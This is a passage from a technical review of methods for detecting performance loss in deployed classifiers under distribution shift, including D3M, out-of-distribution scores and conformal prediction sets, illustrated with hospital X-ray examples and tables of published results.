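Its assumption is also equivalent to its conclusion apart from sampling error, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, so the 99 percent is a record of results on these datasets and doesn't prove that the next one will give similar results. They have reason to expect the record to continue because nobody chooses the correct labels to make the deployed model look bad, whereas they train the critic to do that.

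They also predicted that the bound would fail under domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled deployment inputs to teach a network features that look the same for source and deployment data. If a critic can hardly tell the two apart, it can't disagree much more on deployment data than on source data, so Δ stays small even when the deployed model is wrong. For networks trained this way, the logit bound held in only 75 percent of cases, although the bound from internal features still held in all of them.

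### D3M

Both methods require labelled source data for as long as the model is in use, and Detectron also trains new models for every batch. A hospital that buys a model may have no right to its training records. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to work without source data after release.

In the first stage, the developer trains a network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a mean and a variance for every logit instead of a single value. Training rewards a high probability for the correct label and penalises logit distributions that are far from a standard normal distribution. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.

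The second stage records how much disagreement is normal. The developer draws a batch of m held-out source inputs, with replacement. For each input, the program draws logits from the last layer's distribution, turns them into probabilities and samples a class from them. It calculates the share of the batch on which the sampled class differs from the deployed model's prediction. It does this 5,000 times for each batch and keeps the highest share. Repeating the procedure on 1,000 resampled batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.

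During deployment, the monitor calculates the maximum disagreement rate for m inputs in the same way. At a 10 percent significance level, it sounds an alarm if that rate reaches the 90th percentile of the stored rates.

D3M's maximum disagreement over many draws is a substitute for the most contradictory model that Detectron would train. D3M also chooses the class at random, because different draws from the last layer mostly agreed with the deployed prediction. This random choice makes D3M resemble a confidence alarm. Without temperature scaling, the chance that the random class differs from the deployed prediction equals one minus the model's confidence. The average disagreement over many draws is therefore one minus the average confidence, and the maximum is higher only by chance. For 50 inputs, each with a confidence of 0.9, the average draw disagrees on five and the highest of 5,000 draws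 disagrees on about 14.

Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which means no scaling, in every experiment except Camelyon17, where they used 2. D3M would probably not detect a shift that leaves confidence high, as heavy sensor noise did for some satellite encoders.

The three methods divide the work differently:

| Method | Before use | For each new batch | Source data needed in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
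| Detectron | Up to 500 short training runs per batch size | Up to five short training runs | Labelled training and validation data |
| Discrepancy bound | Nothing beyond normal training | Training of several linear critics | Labelled data to train and test the critics |
| D3M | Training with a Bayesian last layer, then 1,000 calibration rounds | One pass through the network and repeated random draws | None, only the stored rates |

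Training and calibrating D3M a single time took under five minutes for a small heart-disease model and under an hour for Camelyon17. However, D3M is sensitive to its settings, so a developer must repeat the process many times to find good ones. D3M also has to be part of the model from the start. A hospital with a finished product could not add D3M without the supplier's help, but the hospital could train a critic on the product's logits if it had labelled source data.

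### How often they detected a real loss

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on three shifts that lower accuracy. In the first, a heart-disease model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The other two shifts were CIFAR-10.1 and a new hospital in Camelyon17. Each cell gives the detection rates with 10 and 50 inputs, in that order. The classifier test trains a model to tell source inputs from deployment inputs, and the distance score compares an input's internal features with those of each source class. The row for Detectron's entropy version comes from Ginsberg and colleagues because Nguyen and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

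| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.24 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.45 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.13 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.82 |
| Classifier test | 0.15 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.59 |
| Distance score | 0.11 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.89 |

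This comparison, in which D3M looks competitive, favours it in three ways. D3M's significance level was 10 percent, while the figures for the other methods exactly match those Ginsberg and colleagues published at 5 percent. A 10 percent level allows twice as many false alarms, which makes detection easier. The D3M team also chose the method's settings partly by how well they detected these same shifts, which a hospital can't do before a shift has happened. Finally, the team counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out source data stayed below 10 percent. A developer could apply that check before release, though this would require extra runs.

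D3M's results also varied a lot between runs. With 50 heart-disease patients, the standard deviation of its detection rate was 0.33, so a run one standard deviation below the average would catch the loss only 36 percent of the time. A hospital would use the monitor from a single run without knowing whether it was a good one. With larger batches of 200 inputs, D3M detected at least 99 percent of the shifted batches on all three tasks, with little variation.

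### The hospital mortality test

A test of harmless change used the D3M team's 14-day mortality model and GEMINI, a collection of Canadian hospital records. The data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, including laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on admissions up to mid-2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021, in batches of 200 patients. Performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms at a 5 percent level. The patient data had changed, though, and they report on their project page that methods that measure the distance between old and new inputs raised many alarms over the same period. Those alarms would have led a hospital to investigate a model that still worked.

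To create a harmful shift, the team trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly as that share rose, and every method detected the decline. This was an easy case because the death rate was 0.8 percent in the younger group and 7.8 percent in the older one, and a simple check of patients' ages would have caught the change. The two experiments support the claim that D3M ignores harmless change, but neither included a moderate loss that a hospital would struggle to notice on its own.

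### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove limits on false alarms and missed performance losses for an idealised version of D3M with two classes. This version searches every model of the chosen type that does about as well as the deployed one on source data, instead of drawing random labels. The proofs also assume no concept shift. None of the three methods could detect a pure concept shift, because the inputs would not change.

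The false-alarm limit applies to a special definition of deterioration, in which a shift counts as deteriorating if at least one of these acceptable models disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on source data. Any real performance loss meets this definition, as long as the correct labelling rule is one of the acceptable models. But a shift can also meet it without any performance loss. If a hospital deploys the classifier that relies on the lungs and then begins to use its portable machine at random, accuracy stays at 100 percent, yet the shift counts as deteriorating and an alarm would count as correct.

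According to the paper, the definition does imply a real loss if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the allowed source error and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and deployment inputs. That distance is the largest possible difference between the shares of source and deployment inputs that belong to any one set. The inputs on which two models disagree are such a set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ. This is less than the condition requires, so no real shift can meet it.

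The idealised monitor can also miss a loss however many inputs it sees, because it compares only the highest disagreement rates. Suppose one acceptable model disagrees with the deployed one on 2 percent of source inputs and 10 percent of new ones, and another disagrees on 12 percent of source inputs and 4 percent of new ones. The maximum falls from 12 to 10 percent, so the monitor raises no alarm, even if the first model is right about every new input and the deployed one is therefore wrong on 10 percent of them. A more accurate deployed model reduces this risk. If all acceptable models had to be right on at least 99 percent of source inputs, no two could disagree on more than 2 percent of them. The second model would no longer qualify, and the monitor would detect the rise from 2 to 10 percent.

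The false-alarm limit is the chosen significance level plus a term that shrinks with more training data and grows with the flexibility of the model type. This term can be small for a linear model with plenty of data, but for a network with millions of weights it is usually too large for the limit to guarantee anything.

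## Do out-of-distribution scores find the inputs a model gets wrong?

Training a second model to disagree with the deployed one takes time and usually requires labelled source data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score needs only one pass through the deployed network and, in some cases, stored information about the source data. Researchers usually judge these scores by how well they separate source inputs from other inputs. But a score can do this well and still be bad at identifying wrong predictions, which is what a hospital mostly needs.

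### Four common scores

The maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, is the model's confidence under another name. A low value counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar:

unfamiliarity = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines all the logits, and a high value counts as unfamiliar:

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

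Logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same softmax probabilities as logits of 5, 4 and 3, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are −2.41 and −5.41, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits.

The other two scores measure distance between features, the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes just before the logits. For the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018, the developer calculates the mean features μ_c of each source class. The developer also calculates one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how source features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

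distance² = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature varies within a class. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within each class. An image 10 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, while an image 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of 100. Euclidean distance would treat the two images alike because, as *ReMaD* (2026) explains, it assumes that clusters are spheres. The Mahalanobis distance allows stretched clusters but assumes that every class has the same shape.

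Nearest-neighbour distance, which Sun and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2022, makes no assumption about shape:

distance = ‖h(x) − h(x₍ₖ₎)‖

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the source input whose features are the k-th closest to those of x. The monitor has to store the features of many source inputs, whereas the Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix.

These scores can rank the same images very differently. Suppose an X-ray classifier uses a single feature, h. In the source data, h follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, centred on −2 for normal images and +2 for pneumonia, and the classes are equally common. Logits of 2h for pneumonia and −2h for normal then give perfectly calibrated probabilities on this data.

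| Image | Confidence | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h = 2, typical pneumonia | 0.9997 | −4.0 | 0 |
| h = 0, halfway between the classes | 0.50 | −0.7 | 4 |
| h = 10, far beyond the pneumonia images | 1.00 | −20.0 | 64 |

Confidence and energy both flag the halfway image, on which the classifier can only guess, but they rate the far image as more familiar than a typical image. The Mahalanobis distance flags the far image but gives the halfway image a fairly ordinary score, since about one source image in 20 lies that far from the mean of its own class.

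### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 X-rays through its classifier, and 200 of them come from a new machine. These counts are invented:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old machine | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| New machine | 170 | 30 | 200 |

A detector that flags exactly the 200 images from the new machine has an AUROC of 1 for finding unfamiliar images. But it catches 30 of the 110 mistakes, and its other 170 flags are on correct predictions. Choosing 200 images at random would catch 22 mistakes on average. If the detector's scores do not otherwise separate correct predictions from mistakes, their AUROC for finding mistakes is 0.54.

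The same detector would be much more useful if the 200 images showed a disease missing from the classifier's list. Every prediction on them would then be wrong, so the detector would catch 200 of 280 mistakes without flagging any correct prediction.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss. It used classifiers for three image collections and paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets had new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. With two network designs, this made 54 tests. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those.

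When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, every image the perfect detector flagged was misclassified by definition. It still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's mistakes in at least half of the 18 tests, because those were on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of the mistakes and also flagged many correct predictions.

One of their examples shows how the result depends on the strength of the shift. A network correctly classified 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images, 80.4 percent after a moderate increase in brightness and 55.2 percent after a larger one. In an equal mix of original and moderately brightened images, a perfect OOD detector would catch 76 percent of the network's mistakes, but 80 percent of the images it flagged would be correctly classified. With the larger increase, it would catch 88 percent of the mistakes,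 and 55 percent of the flagged images would be correctly classified. Researchers who build such a test also have to choose the brightness at which an image stops belonging to the source distribution, because there is no clear threshold.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting mistakes than at detecting unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the ranges found in training, caught the largest share of mistakes but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. A buyer who chose a monitor by its published OOD results could therefore pick one that is worse at catching mistakes.

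They also suggest leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a monitor, because these outliers widen the range it treats as safe. This raised the average share of mistakes caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75 to 77 percent, while precision stayed at about 68 percent.

### Confidence against distance

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared how well scores from several research fields rank a classifier's mistakes below its correct predictions. It tested confidence, entropy, the largest logit, Mahalanobis distance, uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout and methods that train a network to predict its own errors. The classifiers were small convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. The distribution shifts included a new hospital, new camera locations, unseen subtypes,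 image corruption and new classes.

Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate on accepted cases averaged over every level of coverage. Lower is better, and the result depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. These are some of the results for the ViT, in percent:

| Test data | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
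| BREEDS, familiar subtypes | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| BREEDS, unseen subtypes | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subtypes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Wildlife photographs, new species | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| House numbers, new digits | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs added | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Confidence did better than the Mahalanobis distance on every shift in the table that kept the same classes. The distance led on new digits and on added photographs, where every unfamiliar image counts as a mistake. For new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so scores were not penalized for missing them. Even with that advantage, the distance did worse than confidence on new wildlife species.

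Across all the realistic shifts, none of the more elaborate methods consistently beat plain confidence or its dropout-averaged version. The single-feature classifier suggests one reason, which is that when the classes stay the same, many mistakes lie near the boundary between two classes, where an input can have low confidence but an ordinary distance from the training data. Confidence was still an imperfect score. On BREEDS, its AURC (lower is better) was about 55 times as high for unseen subtypes as for familiar ones.

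Low numerical precision can also spoil a confidence score. Computers usually store these scores in 32 bits, which rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting logits to 64 bits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Storing logits in 16 bits to save disk space could make the score much worse at detecting errors.

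### Missing the unfamiliar inputs too

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these scores are unreliable even for finding unfamiliar inputs, which is what they were designed to do. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes from one another, but those features may not separate these classes from anything else. The researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

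To test how much a better distance formula could help, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of unfamiliar images. A real monitor could not do this, because it would need examples of the shift in advance. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets from ImageNet. Its AUROC on a hard set was below 0.95 with features from the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

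Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose the best directions without knowing which shift will occur.

The performance of distance scores also depends on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that one network with 87.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet missed 58.2 percent of images from outside its classes, while another with 84.5 percent accuracy missed 31.3 percent. The paper traces much of the problem to large differences in the overall size of the feature lists, which distort the distances, and rescales every list to the same overall size. *TrustMix* (2026) instead averages distances from several layers, which gave a better OOD signal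 in deeper networks than the last layer alone. A hospital that upgrades to a more accurate classifier should retest its distance alarm, because the alarm may have become worse.

Scores based on logits fail for a different reason. They struggle to separate unfamiliar images from familiar but ambiguous ones, such as ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, because a network is often unsure about the ambiguous ones. The AUROC for this separation was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. In a language test, a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another accepted as familiar more than 90 percent of the examples from two other datasets.

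Not all of these failures matter when monitoring for performance loss. A network is more likely to be wrong about a photograph of several objects, so low confidence is a reasonable warning. SNLI, one of the two language datasets, has the same task and labels as the training data, so the model may classify many of its examples correctly. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Jaeger and colleagues. Confidence measures doubt about the label, which is a weak guide to where an input came from but a better guide to whether the prediction is wrong.

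This advantage does not extend to every kind of model. In survival prediction, a larger logit can mean a higher risk of death rather than a more confident prediction. *CURE-OOD* (2026) found higher logits on medical scans made with unfamiliar settings, so a score designed for classifiers could rank those scans as more familiar.

Outlier exposure, which trains a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs, improved detection on most of the benchmarks Li and colleagues tried, but it reduced accuracy on shifted images of the original classes by more than 10 percent. A hospital that adopted it to detect a change of machine could make its classifier worse on images from the new machine.

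### From single inputs to a batch

A monitor can pool the scores of m inputs in two simple ways:

mean score = (1/m) Σᵢ s(xᵢ)

flagged share = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) > t]

The developer might set the threshold t at the 95th percentile of the source scores. Out of 1,000 X-rays similar to the source data, about 50 would then score above t, with a standard deviation of about seven. If 75 X-rays in a batch of 1,000 scored above t, that would suggest the data had changed.

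A few extreme inputs can dominate the mean. If the squared distance averages 13 and ten of the 1,000 images are replaced by unreadable scans with a squared distance of 513, the mean rises to 18, as it would if every image's squared distance had increased by 5. The flagged share rises only from 5 to about 6 percent, and ten extra flags are well within ordinary variation. The flagged share is therefore the better measure if the scans are a nuisance, but the worse one if the ten images come from patients at a new clinic whom the classifier misdiagnoses.

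The mean distance can also fall unexpectedly on new data. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) measured distances for skin-lesion images from the classifiers' original source and from another dataset. In three groups of training runs, the median squared distance was 13.5, 14.1 and 13.2 on the original source, and 8.6, 9.0 and 8.1 on the new data. The distance was lower on the new data for all 13 saved models. By this measure the new images were more familiar than the old ones, so an alarm that sounded only when the distance rose would have stayed silent. An alarm for changes in either direction could have detected the difference, but the direction would not have shown whether accuracy had fallen.

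A higher score also doesn't identify the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each score separated the familiar images well from every unfamiliar set, but its values for the different unfamiliar sets overlapped heavily. Likewise, the flagged share of the 200 images from the new machine would be the same whether the classifier got 30 of them wrong or all of them.

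*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely batch scores follow accuracy, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it reports the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy across the models. The scores include an energy-based batch score and a dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's features. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) serves as a comparison.

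| Shifted data | Energy | Dispersion | ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | −0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cell images, new batches | −0.89 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Wildlife photographs, new locations | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Online comments, demographic shift | 0.50 | −0.85 | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The energy score's correlation was negative on 23 datasets and positive on six, so an operator would need to know the sign in advance to tell whether a rise in the score meant better or worse predictions. Dispersion had a correlation above 0.7 on seven datasets and ATC on 19, but ATC was almost useless for the chest X-rays. Nine of the ten methods in the benchmark passed 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but only two did on Camelyon17, so success on artificially corrupted images is weak evidence that a score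 will work at a new hospital.

These correlations also come from comparing many models on one dataset, whereas a hospital has one model and compares this month's inputs with last month's. A score could rank models correctly on a fixed dataset and still respond to harmless changes in one model's inputs.

### When a correct prediction still deserves a flag

Guérin and colleagues treat a flag on a correct prediction as a drawback, because the system rejects a usable answer. The flag may still be justified when the input is outside the system's intended use. Suppose the developers tested the X-ray classifier only on adults, and a doctor uses it for a five-year-old. The prediction may be right, but the doctor has no measured accuracy for children to rely on, and one correct prediction is little evidence that the next child's will be correct. Aviation regulators have a similar concern. *Unifying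 Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, cites the European Union Aviation Safety Agency among the authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring.

This argument supports checking whether inputs fall within the limits of intended use, but the check need not use an OOD score. A child's X-ray may have much the same features as an adult's, but the recorded age shows that the patient is a child. If the developers can define a limit by age, body part or machine model, a simple rule will be more reliable than an OOD score. An OOD score is more useful for problems that nobody records, such as a failing sensor.

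Distance can also reveal changes that confidence does not respond to, as with the image at h = 10. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested this on electrical recordings of brain activity. The Mahalanobis distance detected altered recordings better than scores based on the network's predictions when the researchers resampled the signal, shuffled its channels or changed the reference electrode. A wrong setting or a misplaced cable could cause similar changes, which staff could correct once alerted. The advantage depends on the features, though. When Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch, distance did no better than chance on unseen subtypes.

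Adding the two kinds of score together does not reliably solve the problem. When Li and colleagues summed normalised confidence and Mahalanobis scores, detection improved for some networks on photographs of textures but did not clearly improve on two other datasets. A hospital would probably do better to keep the alarms separate, sending low-confidence cases to a radiologist and checking the equipment when the distance changes. Two alarms will produce more false alarms than one at the same thresholds, so the hospital would have to make each alarm less sensitive and accept that it will miss more problems.

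## What do conformal prediction sets show under shift?

A hospital that sends every X-ray with confidence below 0.6 to a radiologist has no guarantee about how many mistakes the model makes at higher confidence. Conformal prediction uses labelled source data to choose a threshold, then gives each input a prediction set containing every label that meets it. If new inputs resemble the source data, the sets are guaranteed to contain the correct label at least as often as the developer specified, for example 90 percent of the time.

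### How to build a set

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of n labelled source examples that the developer kept out of training. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits an input. A common choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y.
2. Compute this score for the correct label of each calibration example, and sort the n scores.
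3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α and find the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This score is the threshold q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

With 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, q is the 901st smallest score. If q is 0.60, each set contains every label whose probability is at least 0.40. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.42 for fluid and 0.08 for normal has the set {pneumonia, fluid}.

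Conformal prediction guarantees that P(Y is in the set) ≥ 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. With 1,000 calibration examples, exchangeability makes the new example's score equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 901. The classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one will produce larger sets.

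Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label. The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over all inputs, so coverage can be poor for rare classes even when the average is high. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction on plant photographs in which a few species were much more common than the rest. One network reached 89.9 percent coverage overall, but its average coverage per species was only 50.5 percent.

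An operator can count the labels in each prediction set without knowing the right answer, so set size can serve as a signal when the correct labels are unavailable. Checking coverage requires those labels.

### Two shifts with the same loss of accuracy

Suppose the hospital runs its model on 1,000 new X-rays from the old machine. On 800 of them, one label has a probability of 0.90, so the set contains only that label. On the other 200, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, so the set contains two labels. Both kinds of set include the correct label 90 percent of the time, and the more probable label in a two-label set is correct half the time.

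A new machine might blur the images, so that 700 of them now get two-label sets. Or a new subtype of pneumonia might appear that looks like fluid. In that case, the classifier's confidence stays the same, but its one-label sets are now right only 65 percent of the time.

| 1,000 X-rays | One-label sets | Two-label sets | Mean set size | Coverage | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old machine | 800 | 200 | 1.2 | 90% | 82% |
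| Blurred images | 300 | 700 | 1.7 | 90% | 62% |
| New subtype | 800 | 200 | 1.2 | 70% | 62% |

Accuracy falls by 20 points in both cases. With the blurred images, the sets grow enough to keep coverage at 90 percent, so the operator can see the change. With the new subtype, set sizes stay the same even though 300 of the 1,000 sets lack the correct label. Coverage is also no substitute for accuracy, because coverage does not fall on the blurred images.

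When a conformal score uses only the predicted probabilities, the size of the prediction set changes only if those probabilities change. Set size, like confidence, can therefore miss a loss in performance that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Empty sets and low p-values

If a heavily blurred X-ray gets label probabilities of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, no label reaches the 0.40 threshold and the set is empty. Less confident predictions can therefore produce smaller sets. If half of the 700 doubtful images above had empty sets, the mean size would be 1.0, lower than before the shift. A monitor should count the sets of each size separately instead of averaging them.

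An empty set never contains the correct label, so coverage can't exceed the share of non-empty sets. If 40 percent of this week's sets are empty, coverage is at most 60 percent, and the operator can calculate this limit without any labels. Accuracy may still exceed that limit, because the most probable label can be correct even when it falls below the threshold for inclusion in the set.

A conformal p-value gives more detail than membership in the set:

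p(x, y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

The prediction set contains the labels with p-values above α. If only four of 1,000 calibration scores are at least as large as the score of the best label, that label's p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. This means that on source data, the classifier rarely gives a correct label so little probability. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) uses p-values to decide whether to accept a prediction, comparing each input with calibration examples of the predicted class. *WATCH* (2025) uses p-values in conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence of change over time.

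*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) treats an empty prediction set as a sign that the input is an outlier. Whether outliers get empty sets depends on the score used to build them. With the score 1 − p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the model's probability for label y, an X-ray very different from the pneumonia images will still get a set containing one label if the model gives that label a probability of nearly 1.

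The choice of α also affects what an operator sees. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested a classifier of astronomical spectra on objects from outside its known classes. With a 95 percent target, the sets for these unfamiliar objects averaged 1.82 labels, compared with 1.37 for familiar ones. With an 80 percent target, 40 percent of the unfamiliar objects' sets were empty. But with a 90 percent target, 77.5 percent of unfamiliar objects and 89 percent of familiar ones got a single label, which was always wrong for the unfamiliar objects. An operator could build sets at several values of α from the same probabilities with almost no extra computation.

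### Set size and coverage in experiments

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) found that prediction sets grew as a skin-lesion classifier made more errors. They developed the classifier mainly on images from dermatoscopes, which are magnifying skin cameras, and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, fell from 74 to 55 percent. Mean set size rose from 1.56 to 1.89, and the share of one-label sets fell from 51 to 26 percent. Coverage fell only from 90.4 to 84.2 percent, because the larger sets still included the correct label for many of the images that the classifier newly got wrong.

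*Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (2025) also found the sets helpful. A lymphoma classifier misclassified 129 of 789 samples from another source, and the conformal method flagged 112 of those 129 as uncertain. How useful such flags are also depends on how many correct predictions are flagged for review.

Other shifts produced much larger losses of coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight classification tasks on supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same shift in time, but their losses of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points, with three tasks losing more than 70. On the worst tasks, entropy fell, meaning that the models became more certain as their prediction sets became less reliable. An alarm triggered by rising uncertainty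 would therefore have missed these failures.

Lee also tried three standard measures of change in the inputs. They detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their values had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. Each model's reliance on its most important input feature was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83, and developers can measure it before release. However, the model with the smallest loss also relied heavily on one feature, and the relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks than for the type of decision-tree model that Lee mainly used.

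*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similarly large drop in coverage for five models of chronic kidney disease. With a 90 percent target, coverage was 80 to 98 percent on the original test data and 21 to 25 percent on a demonstration set of records from another source. Both studies show that a product's stated guarantee is little evidence of how it will perform at a new site.

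Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison of set size with coverage in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*. They calibrated image classifiers on source data with a 90 percent coverage target and tested them on shifted images. They also tried a label-free repair, which multiplies every class's probability by u² before applying the threshold. The factor u is the larger of 1 and the 90th percentile of entropy on the new images.

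| Test data | Coverage | Mean set size | Coverage after repair | Mean set size after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 81% | 2.5 | 91% | 7.6 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 50% | 3.4 | 72% | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 3% | 3.4 | 27% | 15.1 |
| Wildlife photographs | 84% | 3.9 | 88% | 5.5 |
| Cell images | 84% | 81.8 | 90% | 137 |
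| Satellite images | 87% | 6.2 | 96% | 15.3 |

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A had the same mean set size before the repair, although one had 50 percent coverage and the other had 3 percent. An alarm based on set size would have treated the two shifts as equally serious. Set sizes also varied little on corrupted images, regardless of coverage.

The repair restored coverage on mild shifts but not on the hardest ones, and it has no formal guarantee. It relies on entropy rising, so it can't help much when the model is confident but wrong. The X-ray classifier has three classes, so its entropy can't exceed 1.10, and the repair could lower the probability threshold from 0.40 to no less than 0.33.

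Set size can respond strongly to a mild shift if the coverage target is high enough. At a 99 percent target, Kasa and Taylor found that mean set size rose from 32 labels on ImageNet to 51 on ImageNet-V2, while accuracy fell by 12 points and coverage by only two. A high target lowers the probability threshold for including a label, so a model that becomes slightly less certain across many classes produces larger sets.

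Some label-free repairs make set size useless as a signal. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses one that recalibrates the threshold on new inputs by treating the classifier's own predictions as correct labels. With an 80 percent target, the new threshold always accepts about 80 percent of those predictions, however many are wrong. In the paper's experiments, the mean set size stayed near 0.80 at all 41 levels of shift. On one set of noisy photographs, coverage was only 42 percent.

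The position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that conformal methods detect a shift only after the prediction sets grow, and that they do not identify the kind of shift. The experiments support both points, except that empty sets can also reveal a shift.

### Weighting for covariate shift

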